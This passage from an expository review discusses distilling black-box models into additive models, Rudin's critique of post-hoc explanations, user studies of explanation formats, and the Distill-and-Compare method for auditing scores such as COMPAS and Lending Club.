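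Rudin adds that an explanation model can reproduce a black box's predictions while using different features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Distilled curves have the same weakness when features are correlated. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions", which also describes distilled curves fairly.

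For additive students, the argument becomes a dilemma. On FICO, the student predicts as well as the network, so a lender could use the student and drop the network. On Bikeshare, the network predicts much better, but the additive curves leave out much of what makes it better. A lender choosing between the two models only needs the readable one to predict as well, although a strict version of the argument would require the student to match the network everywhere. The FICO scores only concern test rows, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact equivalence over a whole domain.

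The January 2018 results allow a more direct test because Tan and colleagues also trained additive models with pairwise interactions directly on the labels, without a network.

| | Network | Additive model trained on labels | Additive model trained on network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car "lemons" (AUC) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Bikeshare (RMSE) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
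| Store sales (RMSE) | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

On three of the four data sets, the additive model trained on labels was at least as accurate as the network, which supports Rudin's view. The network was more accurate on the fourth, Bikeshare, but the distilled model explained it poorly there, differing from it by 0.58. Distillation made the additive model slightly more accurate on two data sets and less accurate on the other two, so there is little reason to distil a network just to get a better additive model.

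The network was a weak baseline on store sales, however. Ordinary boosted trees, also a black box, had an error of 0.84 there. So a black box clearly beat the additive model on both regression tasks but on neither classification task. Rudin would probably respond that this static comparison leaves out the benefit of reading a model and then improving the data. In a project on New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while reworking the data after interpreting the results helped much more. An analyst who saw the problem with Bikeshare could add a single feature combining hour and working day, which would let an additive model represent that interaction.

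Rudin's claim about trust seems too strong for distillation, because someone who can run the network can compare it with the student on any case and see where they disagree. The FICO check was a small example of this.

Many people who need an explanation cannot replace the model. An auditor or a customer, for example, may have access only to a vendor's scores. In *Explanation & Interpretability*, slides for a 2020 tutorial, Caruana recommends black-box explanation for people who lack the training data, were given a finished model, must use a particular kind of black box, or want to understand a complex pipeline from end to end. He recommends that people who train the model themselves use a "glass-box" model, which they can read directly, because it offers "exact intelligibility, not approximate".

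Caruana was already arguing against deploying black boxes while working on distillation. The abstract of a September 2018 talk, @Scale's *Friends don’t let friends deploy black-box models* (2018), described how accuracy must often be traded for intelligibility, and presented additive models as a way to avoid this trade-off. Caruana (2022) went further in a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calling the trade-off "no longer true for tabular data". In an interview with Sean Sylvia, *Opening the “Black Box”*, Caruana said that people were asking whether health care should require glass-box models for all work with tabular data, and welcomed the attention to the problem.

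Caruana and Rudin mostly agree about what to build, but they differ over how useful it is to explain existing black boxes. Tan and colleagues mention Rudin's view in the 2023 article but do not answer it directly.

### How hard additive models are to explain

Some explanations are hard to compute even for an additive model. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how the computing time for several kinds of explanation grows with the size of the model. SHAP values are easy to compute for an additive regression model made of splines, because the value for a feature is the height of its curve minus the curve's average. This formula no longer holds for a classifier that outputs only yes or no, because of the final threshold, and the problem becomes intractable in the worst case. The distilled students output logits, so their SHAP values are easy to compute as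 long as the user wants to explain the logit and not the final decision.

The type of curve also matters. Bassan and colleagues prove that when features are continuous, SHAP values are hard to compute for curves built from boosted trees, even in regression. The difficulty disappears if each feature takes only a fixed, limited set of values. Software for additive models commonly sorts features into bins, so in practice SAT should rarely be harder to work with than the spline student, SAS.

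Interactions make explanations harder to compute. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, however the other features vary within a given range. For a sum of single-feature networks, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the size of the model. If the model also includes joint terms, even ones limited to a small fixed number of features, finding the smallest set is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network.

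Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around this. One is to require that the interacting features form small separate groups. The other is to require a stricter guarantee, which must hold even if the features left free could take different values in different joint terms. They tested the grouped version on a bicycle-rental classification task. Accuracy was 91.6% with terms of up to two features, 91.8% with up to three and 93.0% with up to four. The search finished for every case with two or three features per term, but became much harder with four. A reader can still inspect the plots of SAT + pairs, but the joint terms an additive student needs on Bikeshare make it harder to prove anything about its individual predictions.

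## What people learned from the explanations

Tan and colleagues included a user study in the 2023 article to test whether people who look at the curves understand the network correctly, which fidelity and accuracy scores don't show. The 50 participants were either PhD students in science and engineering or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw one explanation of the large Bikeshare network and used it to answer six questions.

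### Six explanations of one network

All six explanations were distilled models, but they took different forms. SAT-5 showed curves for five features, and SAT-2 showed curves for only the hour and the temperature. DT-4 and DT-2 were decision trees of depth 4 and 2, so a reader reached a prediction by answering at most four or two yes-or-no questions. SPARSE-2 was a linear formula with two features. RULES-5 was a list of five if-then rules, one of which predicted a demand of 5 at 5 p.m. on working days. The rules could overlap because Tan and colleagues found no software that produced non-overlapping rules for regression.

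DT-4 was the largest tree that people could read on a letter-size page. It used hour, temperature, year, working day and season, so the team gave SAT-5 the same five features. None of the explanations was nearly as accurate as the network.

The questions asked people to name the most important feature, rank all the features, describe how demand depends on the hour, and list the features that raise demand. People also had to work out how the prediction at 11 a.m. changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees, and to find an error in the data. (The error was that demand looked low in spring and high in winter.)

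In three stages, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 24 people to SAT-5 or DT-4, then 14 people to SAT-2 or DT-2, and finally 12 people to SPARSE-2 or RULES-5. The percentages they report imply that the groups within each stage were equal in size.

| | SAT-5 | DT-4 | SAT-2 | DT-2 | SPARSE-2 | RULES-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (implied) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Error of the explanation (RMSE) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
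| Ranked top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Computed the change in prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Mean time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

### Which differences could be chance

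People with SAT-5 did better than people with DT-4 on every measure in the table, but the groups were small and the article gives no significance tests. Nine of 12 people described the daily peaks with SAT-5, and none did with DT-4. If both formats worked equally well, a gap at least this large would arise about three times in 10,000 (p = 0.0003 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). The other gaps are much weaker evidence. Nine people with SAT-5 and seven with DT-4 ranked the top two features correctly (p = 0.67), and four and one, respectively, found the error (p = 0.32). Times varied so much from person to person that the gap of nearly six minutes could also be chance (p is about 0.2 on a t-test).

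The small trees, however, were clearly better for computing a change in prediction. All seven people with DT-2 did this correctly, compared with one of the seven with SAT-2 (p = 0.005). This is probably because a tree gives its predictions as numbers, while someone with a curve has to estimate two heights by eye and subtract them. Printing the values next to the curve might remove much of this disadvantage. The study's two firmest results are that curves were better for seeing the shape of a relationship and that very small trees were better for an exact calculation.

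The result on daily peaks also depends on what each explanation contained. DT-2 had at most three splits and used at least one on temperature, so it could divide the day into no more than three bands, too few to show two peaks with quiet hours before, between and after them. SPARSE-2 modeled the effect of the hour as a straight line, and all six of its readers described demand as rising through the day. DT-4 had more splits, but they were shared among five features. People may have missed the peaks partly because the tree showed them poorly or not at all. Four of the six people with RULES-5 found the rush-hour pattern, which was explicit in some of the rules.

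The curve for hour also doesn't distinguish weekdays from weekends, so someone who described two daily peaks got credit for an answer that is wrong at weekends. None of the six questions asked about an interaction, so the study tested additive explanations on the kind of question they handle best.

The ranking task has a different problem, because Tan and colleagues based the "correct" order partly on the size of the SAT curves and partly on a standard importance score for the tree. For five of the 12 people with DT-4, the only mistake was swapping the last two features, season and working day. Their order may have been right for the network, because working day matters mostly through its interaction with the hour. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, people with SAT-5 averaged 0.94 and those with DT-4 averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

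No group saw SHAP values or partial dependence, so the study cannot show that people learn more from distillation than from those methods. People would presumably read partial dependence curves about as well as the distilled model's curves. The study supports curves as a way to present explanations, but it used only one data set, whose main pattern is familiar to anyone who commutes.

### Reading a plot and trusting it

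Tan and colleagues told people that the data contained an error, and two thirds of those with SAT-5 still didn't find it. Data scientists at work get no such warning. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote, looked at how they use InterpretML's additive models and the SHAP package applied to boosted trees in a more realistic setting. The researchers planted faults in census data on income. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which created a spike in the predictions at that age.

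They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the tools. The session covered six common problems, and each person noticed 2.5 of them on average. Only four people voiced suspicion or confusion about the ages in the data. Three people noticed that two features held the same information about education, a fault that makes each feature look less important than it is. Yet people rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One person who saw the spike at age 38 in the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

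A survey of 197 data scientists found similar problems. About two thirds gave the model a high rating for readiness to deploy. For roughly half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but rated it just as ready to deploy. Fewer than 2% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the plot for a single feature, and nearly half did not understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

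The survey also comes closest to the missing comparison with SHAP. People with additive models answered questions about the plots more accurately than people with SHAP, felt surer that they understood them and reported less mental effort. Kaur and colleagues had registered these comparisons in advance. But the two tools explained different models and drew their plots differently, and some of the researchers had helped build InterpretML. The researchers also trained the additive models directly on the data, so the curves described those models exactly. Distilled curves only approximate the model they explain, so people who trust them without question could also be misled by errors in the approximation.

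### Auditing a score from outside

Outside auditors often cannot run the model, because a company may sell a risk score without releasing the model or letting anyone test it on new cases. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) adapted distillation to this situation in *Distill-and-Compare*. Their method needs only a table that lists some features of each person, the person's score, and what happened later.

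The auditor trains two additive models on the same rows. The mimic model learns to predict the score, and the outcome model learns to predict the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If sᵢ and oᵢ are the two models' curves for feature i, the auditor examines the difference

dᵢ(z) = sᵢ(z) − oᵢ(z)

at each value z. A positive difference means that people with that value received higher scores than the outcomes justify. Additive models suit this purpose because one can subtract their curves, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. The curves must share a scale, so Tan and colleagues first transformed any score that did not rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. They also refitted both models on many random splits of the data to put a confidence interval around each difference.

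Caruana and colleagues checked the mimic model on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave zero to all the other features. The second score was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

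The findings about Lending Club, the source of the Loan data in the benchmarks, were less certain because the company's inputs were unknown. The mimic model's error was 2.60 on a scale from 2 to 36, compared with 3.27 for a linear model and 2.48 for a random forest. An early version of the work found that the company's model probably ignored income and the purpose of the loan, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias in “Black Box” Algorithms* (2017). Ignoring income may be reasonable because it is self-reported, but purpose helps predict risk, since small-business loans are much riskier than loans for weddings.

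Tan and colleagues also found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008 than for later ones. In the outcome model, this interaction added as much as 0.2 to the log-odds of default, which raises the odds by about 22%. The effect was much smaller in the mimic model. The researchers suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model as conditions changed. Hindsight could explain the gap equally well, because the outcome model learned from defaults that had not yet happened when the company scored the loans.

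### COMPAS and the missing inputs

Tan and colleagues studied COMPAS, the reoffending score, using data on fewer than 7,000 people that ProPublica had obtained from Broward County through a public records request. The mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. They differed for people aged 18 and 19, whose scores were low although the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest. Judging by the outcomes, scores were also too high for African Americans and for women, and too low for white people and for men.

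Some of these groups were small, as only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination against African Americans, in which case the comparison would understate the bias in the score.

More concerning, the mimic model copied COMPAS poorly, with an error of 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 10. The additive form was probably not the cause, because a random forest, which can represent interactions, had an error of 2.02. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. These results suggest that COMPAS used information that was not in the table.

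Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. Suppose COMPAS used employment history, which also predicts reoffending, but the auditor's data leave it out. The mimic model and the outcome model would then both tend to make large errors on people with unusual employment histories. The auditor therefore checks whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. The intervals for the other three scores were all close to zero, the widest being 0.00 to 0.03 for Lending Club. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's data probably lack one or more important inputs.

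The conclusion is plausible, especially given how badly every model copied COMPAS, but a correlation of about 0.1 is weak and could have other causes. For instance, people with middling risk may be harder for both models to predict. The test can also detect a missing input only if that input predicts the outcome, which limits its use in audits of bias. If a company used an input that raised some people's scores without predicting the outcome, omitting it would not make the outcome model less accurate, and the two models' errors need not correlate.

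The missing inputs affect how to interpret the race result. MIT Technology Review reported that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, says the score does not use race. If that is true, and if the table had contained every input, the mimic model should have shown little or no effect of race, as it did in Chicago. The effect it did show may stand in for missing inputs that correlate with race, which is close to Rudin's objection to ProPublica's own analysis. Tan and colleagues included race on purpose, because a score can be biased without using it. Their result suggests a racial disparity that the recorded features don't account for, but it can't show which input causes the disparity or whether that input is legitimate.

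Outside auditors can therefore use the differences between the two models to decide what to investigate, but usually can't tell from them why a score behaves as it does. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several possible explanations for what they found in COMPAS. For example, the youngest defendants' low scores might come from a formula too simple to represent how youth interacts with sex and the seriousness of the charge. To check a suspicious curve directly, as Tan and colleagues did on the FICO data, an auditor would need a list of COMPAS's inputs and permission to run it on chosen cases.
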